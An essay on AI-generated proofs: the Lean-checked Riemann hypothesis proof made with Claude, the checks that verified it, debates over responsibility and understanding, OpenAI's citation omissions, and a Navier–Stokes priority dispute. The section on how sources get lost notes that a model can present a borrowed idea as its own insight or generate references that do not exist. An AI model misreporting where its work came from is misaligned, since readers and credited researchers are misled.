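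In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of the calculations. The journal published it anyway in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to formalize the whole proof, which his team finished in 2014.

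Hales held himself to a high standard of responsibility. When the referees could not vouch for the result, he spent more than a decade on a version that did not depend on their judgment. He could also explain why his argument worked, as Appel and Haken could for their proof of the four-color theorem. Only the calculations were too long for a person to read. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, its formal check was almost complete, but no one could explain the proof.

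### Alpöge's announcement

Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. The hypothesis is that every other zero is a complex number with real part exactly 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to its expected value. Thousands of published results assume that the hypothesis is true.

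On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes Alpöge as a serious number theorist with a junior fellowship at Harvard and a job at Anthropic. The note covers work done from 6 October to 16 November and describes the mathematics only in fragments.

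The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous hypothesis for curves over finite fields, number systems with only finitely many elements. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes to high multiplicity at every point of the curve. A polynomial has a limited number of zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if each point accounts for many of them, the curve can't have many points. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for the ordinary integers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another.

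By that account the result is AI-generated, although Alpöge did much more than type a question. Torres reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's repeated, expert guidance of Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The note is the main evidence for this division of labor. Alpöge had little motive to understate his own part, except that a larger role for Claude suited his employer. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and Alpöge wrote that the cynical interpretation of this timing was false.

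He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. He said this was because the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that three days later Alpöge called this figure a "joke" and said, "I really was yoloing a lot in there." The real length was about 60,000 pages.

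That admission did not affect the mathematics, because by then nobody was relying on Alpöge's word. In an ordinary paper, it would have damaged the credibility of the result as well as the author, because readers would have wondered what else in the paper was a joke.

### How people checked it

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the whole library without errors on the day of the announcement. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) contains the logs, the exported proof and instructions for repeating each check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The organizations that develop Lean and Mathlib endorsed the declaration, which follows four questions that Buzzard set out eight days before Alpöge's note. Together, the checks addressed the main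 ways a Lean proof can mislead.

| What could go wrong | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis. | Experts in Lean and number theory read the definition, which was already in Mathlib. | It matches the classical statement. |
| The library quietly redefines a term. | Two tools compared its theorems with a separate file that imports only Mathlib. | The statements are identical. |
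| The proof has a gap or an extra axiom. | Volunteers listed the axioms and searched for "sorry". | It uses only the three standard axioms. |
| Lean's kernel has a bug. | Volunteers ran several independent checkers. | None rejected the proof. |
| The code interferes with the check. | Volunteers checked an exported copy that contains no running code. | The checkers accepted it. |

The statement is short enough for a patient outsider to follow. It is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, excluding the trivial zeros and the point s = 1, where the function has no ordinary value. Four further theorems cover the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. People often use the same name for the hypothesis about broader families of functions, which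 these theorems don't cover.

The statement also passed an indirect test. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's library with an existing formalization and got a checked proof of Robin's inequality. A statement that was true for a trivial reason, like the one about twin primes above, would have been very unlikely to yield that proof. Other formalization projects could use the same test, since deriving a few known consequences from a new statement is often easier than reading thousands of lines of definitions.

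The outside checkers mattered because Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug that Trail of Bits had publicized. If the only evidence had been that the code compiled, it would have been reasonable to doubt the proof. But nanoda, which is written in a different programming language from Lean, also accepted the full proof in under half an hour, and con-leche did so in just over three minutes.

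Some checks were unfinished when the communities announced their confidence. They listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier found that the public runs of that check still had no result the next morning, although the kernel had already accepted all 175,187 files in a different form. Buzzard was still waiting for the full run of Lean's comparison tool. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had both run their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so people were partly using Anthropic's AI to check Anthropic's theorem. Claude only operated the checkers, which anyone could run without it, so this was less circular than it sounds. Dozens of people reported compiling the library themselves and getting the same exported file.

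A much shorter proof soon made most of these details unimportant. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote the seventeen-million-line library in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six available kernels accepted the new version the next day, after a five-hour run, and that its theorems are exactly the original five. The Riemann hypothesis is proved, and the proof no longer depends on the longer version.

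### Can anyone answer for it?

The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants research to be free from dependence on AI models and their owners, responded within hours with its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement argues that no human can reasonably claim to be responsible for such a proof, or even to understand it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. The association also thinks this way of producing proofs "seems designed to excuse humans from responsibility for scientific work."

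The association's claim about understanding was accurate, and Alpöge had said much the same about himself. Its claim about certainty was weak from the first day, and later checks removed most of its remaining support. Nobody has full certainty about a long human proof either, and the Riemann proof has now passed far more stringent checks than nearly any journal paper. The association's claim about responsibility follows only if being responsible for a proof requires understanding all of it. By that standard, hardly anyone could be responsible for a proof as long as that of the classification of finite simple groups. People can still answer for particular parts of the work, such as a definition or a run of a checker. But the association is right that Alpöge released a theorem whose correctness he could not have defended by argument, and that he left strangers to organize much of the checking.

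De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the word "proof". They observe that for most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then grasp them too. A proof therefore gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without relying on someone else's testimony, since they could in principle check it themselves. The magazine that published the essay introduces their proposal as a new definition that requires a proof to be shareable and intelligible and to give people insight, which would exclude AI proofs such as this one.

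The point about testimony is strong, and people who trust Lean often concede it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He does not count himself as *knowing* OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself. But this authority is unusual, because someone with a large enough computer can download the Riemann proof and repeat the check in a few minutes, without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or the Lean community's report. They still have to trust the checker and the machine, and they will learn nothing about why the theorem is true.

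Changing the definition of "proof" seems a poor way to record that loss. If mathematicians call the Riemann hypothesis "not yet proved" in the new sense, people will wrongly think it might be false. It would be clearer to say that it is proved but nobody has explained it.

Others hold that once a checker has accepted a proof, the theorem needs no further guarantor. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad gave a careful version of the premise in 2021, when he wrote that "a formal derivation suffices to justify the informal claim." Terence Tao's remark that a formal proof no longer depends on its author's reputation leads to a similar conclusion, and so does Gowers's extreme case. The Lean and Mathlib communities acted in this spirit when they certified the theorem before anyone could explain it. This view seems right about the truth of the theorem. But the communities' declaration shows that people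 are still involved. They vetted the definition, chose the checkers and wrote "We hereby certify". If the definition had been wrong, they would have had to answer for it. A formal proof moves much of the responsibility for correctness from the author to the people who check it, and reduces the total.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote Avigad and disagree, mainly about what makes a proof valuable. They argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. Mathematicians have learned a great deal from some faulty proofs and may learn nothing from a correct one. They revive a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster, because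 mathematicians invent most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

For about a day, the Riemann proof resembled Rav's oracle, which gives only an answer. But the Lean files also contain an argument that people can study. Rubinstein had a 164-page guide online by 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide was far from complete, since it reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims and proved none of them outright. Rav also argued, in Weatherall and Wolfson's summary, that automated provers are not the kind of thing that can have new ideas. If Alpöge's account of the theta lifts is accurate, that part of Rav's argument has failed.

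### The Clay Institute's rules

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each. Before the institute appoints experts to examine a solution, the solution must be published in a suitable refereed outlet, at least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute's advisers can recommend dividing the prize, and they pay special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on earlier published ideas. If it does, they can recommend that the institute mention the earlier work in the prize citation or give its author a share of the prize.

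Alpöge had not met the publication requirement, so the two-year wait had not started. He told readers that he expected the argument to become much simpler and that he planned a proper write-up and talks. A write-up by someone else might also meet the requirement. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians published detailed accounts of it, and the institute awarded Perelman the prize in 2010. He declined it, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose program Perelman had completed, deserved as much credit.

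AI has made the rule of general acceptance ambiguous. It used to be reasonable to assume that mathematicians would accept a proof only after enough of them had understood it. With the Riemann hypothesis, Kakaes predicted on the first day that if the code passed its checks, they would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute made clear that it cares about understanding. It called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledged that it had devised its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but said that the principles behind them still hold and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding."

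This is a sensible position for a prize meant partly to deepen human understanding, and waiting does little harm now that the truth of the theorem is not in doubt. But it makes the division of credit odd. If understanding is a condition of the prize, the people who explain the proof will be doing a necessary part of the work. Yet the rule about sharing is for people whose earlier ideas the solution used, so it fits Stepanov much better than it fits whoever explains the theta lifts.

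### Who has to vouch for what

It helps to ask separately who vouches for the formal statement of the Riemann proof, who vouches for the check, and who can explain the argument, because these jobs call for different skills and different people can do them. Much of the disagreement about the proof comes from treating responsibility for it as one duty.

Whoever vouches for the statement has to read it, along with the definitions it depends on, and confirm that its meaning matches the announcement. That person needs to know both Lean and the subject. Most of this work was already done for the Riemann hypothesis, because the definition was already in Mathlib. A team that publishes a theorem with thousands of lines of new definitions should name the people who have read them, or say that nobody has.

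Vouching for the check takes computing skill but hardly any mathematics. Whoever does it should record which files they checked, which versions and checkers they used, which axioms they found and which runs had not finished. Buzzard set a good example when Anthropic asked him to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims until he saw the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores.

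Explaining the argument, which Alpöge could not yet do, is by far the slowest of the three. It also can't replace the other two, because an author may know an argument thoroughly and still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people, using AI models, had reported problems in the proof.

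Someone who publishes an AI-generated proof should make sure that named people have vouched for the statement and the check before asking anyone to rely on the theorem. The explanation can come later, and from somebody else, as long as the announcement makes clear that it is missing. A number theorist whose paper assumes the Riemann hypothesis can now delete the assumption without understanding theta lifts, but one who hopes to use the proof's method on a different problem will have to wait for the explanation or help write it.

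## Citing the work an AI result draws on

None of the checks on the Riemann proof could show where its ideas came from. Alpöge credited Stepanov's method, so readers know of at least one source. But the people who publish an AI-generated result often don't know its sources, because a language model can use a published idea without citing it.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* sets a sensible standard for citing the work an AI result draws on. It makes human authors responsible for citations and asks them to look actively for the sources that made a result possible. Authors who can't find a satisfactory attribution should say so in the publication.

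### How a source gets lost

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) describes this as an indirect way of "storing" information, through the statistical patterns of the text. A model can still reproduce some passages word for word, but its weights don't record which document it learned each thing from.

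A model is probably more likely to name the person behind an idea if the name and the idea often appeared together in its training data. Mathematicians who use Stepanov's method nearly always mention Stepanov, so a model is likely to do the same. A useful trick in the fifth section of a specialist paper may have no name, and later authors may repeat it without a citation. A model can then learn the trick without learning whose it was. If someone asks for a source, the model generates a reference the same way it generates any other text, and the reference may be wrong or the cited work may not exist.

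The model may also have reached the idea without the paper, by combining standard tools, as people often do. The output looks the same either way. OpenAI published accounts of how its model found the ten proofs it announced in August 2026, but it explains that in these accounts the model "reconstructs how the proof came together", so a borrowed idea could easily appear as the model's own insight.

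It is hard for the people running a model to notice when its result draws on a paper it doesn't cite. Someone who takes an idea from a paper usually remembers reading it, but the operator of a model may never have opened the paper. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't reveal whether its lemmas are borrowed. Plagiarism software looks for matching words, and the model usually changes both the words and the notation. Detection then depends on a specialist recognizing the idea, and few teams include a specialist in every field where a model can now prove theorems.

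### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems." Most readers took this to mean that the model had solved them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. He marked a problem "open" on his site when he didn't know of a published solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed.

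Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had found only solutions already in the literature. He still thought this was valuable, because the literature is hard to search.

The press was harsher. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own, and Futurism's *Do the Math* compared this to copying someone else's homework. Both descriptions blame the model for something a person did. GPT-5 had located papers, as a good librarian would, and anyone could then credit their authors. Weil's post omitted those authors and used the word "found", which could mean either "looked up" or "discovered".

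This error was easy to correct because the papers existed and Bloom knew what his own labels meant, but it still damaged OpenAI's credibility. When the company correctly announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited the October post as a reason for scrutiny.

### The ten advances

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, generated the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also formalized each argument in Lean.

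| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A tighter upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| Binary and spherical codes | Tighter upper limits on how many codewords can stay a given distance apart |
| Non-sofic groups | The first group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Disproved: different groups of a certain rigid kind can have the same von Neumann algebra |
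| Arithmetic circuits | New minimum sizes for circuits and formulas that compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant |
| Quantum parallel repetition | If two entangled players can't always win a game, their chance of winning many copies at once shrinks exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Even approximating the nearest point of a lattice is hard, to within a larger factor than anyone had proved |
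| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | Proved: the largest volume of a convex body whose center of mass is its only interior lattice point |
| Multicolor Ramsey numbers | The number of points that forces a one-colored triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colors |
| Extremal graph theory | Two conjectures disproved, on how many edges a graph can have without containing certain smaller graphs |

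OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per result. This leaves out the cost of developing Astra and the staff's time. It apparently also leaves out failed attempts, since Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success.

Much of the later trouble came from a sentence in the announcement, in which OpenAI claimed that there had been "no progress on the main result for at least a decade" on any of the ten problems, and that most had been stuck far longer.

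### The missing sphere-packing paper

Mathematicians can prove upper limits on how densely equal balls can be packed in 1,000 dimensions, though nobody knows the densest packing. One method, due to Gorbachev, Cohn and Elkies, uses an auxiliary function. The function must never be positive beyond some distance *r* from the center, its Fourier transform (which describes it as a combination of waves) must never be negative, and the two must have the same positive value at the center. Any such function gives a limit on the density, and a smaller *r* gives a better limit.

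Astra's proof determines how good this method can get as the dimension grows. In *d* dimensions, the balls fill at most about 2^(−0.6044*d*) of the space. The best earlier limit, from 1978, was about 2^(−0.5991*d*). An important tool in the proof is the Mellin transform, which describes a function by how it behaves when stretched or shrunk:

M(z) = ∫₀^∞ f(r) r^(z−1) dr

Taking the Fourier transform of *f* replaces z with d − z in M and multiplies by a known factor, so the Mellin transform makes it easier to control a function and its Fourier transform together.

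Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that OpenAI had in effect plagiarized his research. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, OpenAI's sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator. This is probably Cohn and Miller's *Some Properties of Optimal Functions for Sphere Packing* (2016), which examines the Mellin transform of the best possible auxiliary functions in 8 and 24 dimensions. OpenAI published its proof in *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. In the 1 August version, the references for the sphere-packing chapter include two other papers that Miller co-wrote, but not Cohn and Miller (2016).

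Miller publicly criticized OpenAI within two days. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) wrote that OpenAI "seriously underperforms" on citation despite acknowledging the Leiden Declaration, and that he had tried to tell the company. He told Scientific American that OpenAI was deliberately and systematically "running roughshod over the work of others", and that this pointed to research misconduct.

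There is good evidence that OpenAI left out a relevant paper, but little evidence that it did so deliberately. The chapter cites a 1971 textbook and a standard handbook for the rule about z and d − z, so at least part of the method is widely known, and a model could have put the rest together without the 2016 paper. Someone trying to hide their use of Miller's work would also probably not have cited two of his other papers.

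The omission is still unacceptable. The 2016 paper applies the same transform to the same kind of function, and its title includes "optimal functions for sphere packing". Cohn is an author of eight of the 24 works the chapter cites, so checking his other papers would have been an obvious step.

### What OpenAI cited and what it announced

Scientific American also reported a complaint about the non-sofic group, but there the problem was mostly in the announcement.

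A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody could find a group without this property. In 2016 Gábor Kun showed that for groups with a kind of rigidity called property (T), any such approximation splits into well-connected pieces after small changes. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom showed that if there is only one piece, any group that commutes with the rigid one must have a multiplication table whose finite parts fit exactly inside finite groups.

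Kun's theorem could produce many pieces, but Kun and Thom's needed one, so the two didn't connect directly. Astra's argument matches the pieces with each other, extracts a single one, and then applies the 2019 theorem to a group that contains a copy of Thompson's group V. V's multiplication table is known not to fit inside finite groups in this way, and this contradiction shows that the larger group isn't sofic. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary."

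OpenAI credited both sources prominently. The chapter's abstract names Kun's decomposition and the Kun–Thom theorem as the starting point, and the overview explains what each contributes. The Rényi Institute (2026) confirmed that the manuscript identifies them as the two principal inputs. Kun works at the institute, so it would have had reason to complain if he had lost credit.

The announcement mentioned neither source, and "no progress" made it sound as if the field had been stuck. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's "big PR machine". His criticism is fair, because few readers would guess from the announcement that two theorems from the previous decade had supplied much of the proof. The chapter also lists several other routes that people had proposed since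 2020, each depending on an unproved assumption. OpenAI could reply that it had written "on the main result", and that nobody had produced a non-sofic group before. For sphere packing, Astra proved the exact rate that five researchers had published as a conjecture in 2020.

OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It planned "small updates" to the paper that week. It also reworded the announcement to say only that each result resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. That was a real and quick improvement. But OpenAI's promise explicitly covered only correctness, while the Leiden drafters expect authors to answer for citations too.

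### Tracing sources before release

A theorem can be new even if every idea in its proof is old, so checking that nobody has already solved the problem isn't enough. Whoever publishes an AI-generated proof should also list its key steps, meaning the ones that the proof needs and that a specialist wouldn't fill in automatically. AI write-ups can make these steps hard to find, and a reader who can't tell which step matters won't think to ask where it came from. For example, the chapter on quantum games extends a 2016 theorem by Henry Yuen. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the chapter spends pages on routine setup and then introduces the crucial step, deep in the text, as if it were obvious.

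The next task is to search for each step separately, including under names other fields might use. Yuen suspected that operator theorists and functional analysts already knew the techniques in the quantum proof, so a search limited to quantum computing could easily miss them. Authors already in the reference list may well have written other relevant papers, so their work is also worth searching.

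AI can do much of this searching. GPT-5 was already good at it in October 2025, when it found solutions that the list's maintainer had missed. It probably helps to give the model one lemma at a time, without the rest of the proof, and ask where something similar has appeared. A person then has to open the papers and check that they contain the results the model cited.

The write-up of the unit distance result was better in this respect. Mathematicians who explained the AI-generated disproof traced one of its starting points to an idea of Michel, Soundararajan, Ellenberg and Venkatesh. They also noted that using number fields to look for counterexamples was not entirely new.

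The search for sources has to be based on the particular proof, because another proof of the same theorem may have different sources. In August Alpöge gave the ten problems to Anthropic's model Fable, without internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. As quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, he thought Ehrhart's conjecture was the only one where Fable and Astra had found essentially the same argument.

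Specialists should have time to read the write-up before release. Yuen received the quantum proof only a couple of days ahead and was too busy to look at it. Some of these problems had been open for decades, so waiting a few more weeks would have done little harm, although a company may worry about leaks or a competitor publishing first. The company should ask specialists whether the proof is right and where they have seen each key step before. It should also pay them, since finding the proof cost only about $200.

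When the search fails, the authors should say so beside the step concerned, for example: "The model produced Lemma 3.2. We searched for earlier versions and asked two specialists, but found no source." Readers then know what still needs checking, and anyone who recognizes the lemma can write in. A general warning that AI may have used unknown sources would be nearly useless, because it would apply equally to every paper. Even a careful search can't find unpublished sources. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that Thom later asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the non-sofic proof.

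When a missing source turns up, the authors should correct the announcement as well as the paper, because far more people read the announcement. A dated note explaining the change is better than silently rewording or deleting the text, since people who saw the original may otherwise never learn that it was wrong. OpenAI keeps a public history of corrections for its October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that this history listed three withdrawn proofs and 14 repairs within four days. The same page could record missing citations and who reported them.

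The October release also shows how much work careful tracing would take. It covered 372 problems, and searching for one day on each would take one person more than a year and a half. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so for the rest, outsiders can't tell whether somebody gave the model a key idea or pointed it to a paper. Calegari complained about poor attribution in these manuscripts, which is to be expected when so many are released so quickly. A company can reasonably search less thoroughly for minor results, or release them more slowly, but it shouldn't publish hundreds of papers at once and leave the search to the people whose ideas may be in them.

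### Can it be plagiarism if nobody meant to copy?

To plagiarize is to present someone else's ideas or words as one's own. Miller's case for calling the omission plagiarism is strongest when judged by its effect. He loses the same credit whether a person copied his argument or a model absorbed it, and readers get the same false impression of who thought of it. A student who handed in a model's unattributed version of a published argument would probably not be excused for saying that the model did the copying. One commenter on Michael Harris's blog Silicon Reckoner called the omission an "abusive failure to cite a relevant reference".

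Mathematicians often rediscover one another's ideas, and they don't normally call it plagiarism. Someone writes to the author, who apologizes and adds a reference to the next version. People also forget where they first heard an idea. If every missing citation counted as plagiarism, the word would no longer distinguish someone who stole an idea from someone who overlooked a paper, and authors would have more reason to deny a mistake than to fix it.

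A model's reuse of an idea falls somewhere between copying and rediscovery. A paper that has been freely available since 2016 was quite possibly in Astra's training data, so OpenAI can't claim independence as a person who never saw the paper could. But even if the paper was in the data, that wouldn't prove the model used it, and outsiders can't search the data to check whether it was there. A citation rule that depends on whether the model used the paper would therefore be almost impossible to apply.

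It makes more sense to judge people who publish a model's proof by what they did. They should know that a model's output can leave out the sources it draws on. If they searched properly and still missed a paper, they made an honest mistake and should correct it. If they hardly searched, they were negligent, and not intending to copy is a weak excuse. If they learn of the source and keep presenting the idea as new, they are plagiarizing.

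On the public evidence, the sphere-packing omission looks like negligence, because a modest search would probably have found the paper. Whether it also counts as research misconduct depends on formal definitions, which usually require more than an honest error. OpenAI credited Kun and Thom at the start, so the non-sofic chapter was not plagiarism. Weil's post about the Erdős problems was a false claim of discovery. Fournier-Facio wants OpenAI "held to the same academic standards that we are". For a first missing reference, that would mean a prompt correction and perhaps some embarrassment. A company that repeatedly leaves out other people's work should lose the benefit of the doubt, as a mathematician would.

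## Dealing with unpublished and competing work

A literature search can't find unpublished work. When two groups are working on the same problem, or one hears what the other is doing, mathematicians rely on a few mostly unwritten customs. In September 2026, a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, tested whether those customs work with a company that could solve a famous problem in four days.

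### The ordinary customs

Priority, the recognition for obtaining a result first, normally goes to whoever makes a proof public first. If two people reach the same result independently at about the same time, each acknowledges the other and both get credit. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved the prime number theorem in 1896, and textbooks still name both. Groups that learn about each other before publishing often agree to release their papers on the same day. In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay containing the idea of natural selection, which Darwin had been working on for about 20 years. Darwin's friends presented writings by both men at the same meeting.

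By custom, someone who learns of an idea by refereeing a paper, or in a private conversation, also shouldn't use it to beat its author to a result. The custom is less clear once the idea has passed through several people. In 1948 Atle Selberg explained a new formula about primes to Paul Turán, who explained it to a few colleagues in Princeton. One of them, Paul Erdős, quickly used it to prove a further result, which Selberg then used to complete a new and more elementary proof of the prime number theorem. Selberg and Erdős couldn't agree on how to publish the proof and wrote separate papers.

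News that someone has solved a problem, without details of how, has never really been treated as confidential. It usually wasn't much use to competitors anyway. When Dobrushin and Minlos announced their result in 1973, Jaffe's group stopped working on the problem for two years. But in 2026, a rumor that a problem had been solved led OpenAI to start working on it.

### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's program

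The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. A solution "blows up" if the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time.

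The official Millennium Prize problem has four versions, and it is enough to prove one. Versions A and B are that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D are that some smooth flow, pushed by a smooth force, breaks down. (A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats periodically.)

Allowing a force makes a breakdown easier to construct. A mathematician can choose a velocity that blows up, put it into the first equation, and work out what force would produce it. But that force will normally blow up too. The force stays smooth only if the other terms in the equation cancel almost perfectly even as they become enormous.

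Most specialists were looking for blow-ups with computer simulations, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa introduced a method that used no computers. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, built solutions out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is well behaved and needs only a smooth force, but the combination blows up. By 2023 they had proved that a version of the Euler equations breaks down in this way. The combined force from the layers was too rough to satisfy the Millennium Prize rules, so the remaining step was to make it smooth.

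Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, started from this program in his work with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof. Buckmaster has emphasized how much their work relied on the program, and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for the program. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

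### From August to the releases

Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress for most of a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. On 15 August they obtained a proof of blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids with buoyancy. They verified it in Lean a week later. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated version the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and they began rewriting it for human readers.

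OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the company's effort to Tuesday 1 September. OpenAI had heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. The Navier–Stokes rumor was wrong. The pair it concerned had solved related problems and believed they also had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but Lean had not finished checking that proof.

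On 3 September Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI. He said that the rumor was probably about him, that he and Alpöge were collaborating privately, and that they would soon post work in the area. He also wrote that they had chosen not to rush out a Lean file with an unpolished paper. The mathematician replied the same day, asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing, and offered computing power. Buckmaster suggested talking the following week.

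OpenAI's agents found their proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agent started, in a run that cost millions of dollars. The proof establishes versions C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up until the velocity becomes infinite. The company finished checking the proof in Lean on 6 September.

That Sunday Buckmaster spoke twice with the OpenAI mathematician and Sébastien Bubeck, who led the project. Alpöge did not join the calls. OpenAI writes that it contacted the pair once its proof was complete, to offer a joint announcement. It doesn't mention the email of 3 September, although by then one of its mathematicians knew that the pair had unpublished work. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck has acknowledged even earlier contact,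 saying that Alpöge approached an OpenAI employee on the Wednesday, apparently 2 September.

Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster and Alpöge released three results on the Euler equations, the Boussinesq equations and flow through porous materials. Buckmaster apologized for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop", and blamed outside pressure for the hurry. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next morning, about twelve hours later.

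### The calls of 6 September

Buckmaster described the calls in a public statement on 7 September. Bubeck replied on X the next day, and OpenAI published its own account of the project.

| Point | Buckmaster | Bubeck and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in the proof | He first heard that the model had simply received the problem statement. It then emerged that a whole team had tried several approaches. | Bubeck told Alpöge that the proof needed "very little human input". He later said that the team lacked the expertise in fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. |
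| Timing | The pair would publish their Euler result, and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. | OpenAI offered to publish at the same time and to recognize the pair's priority. |
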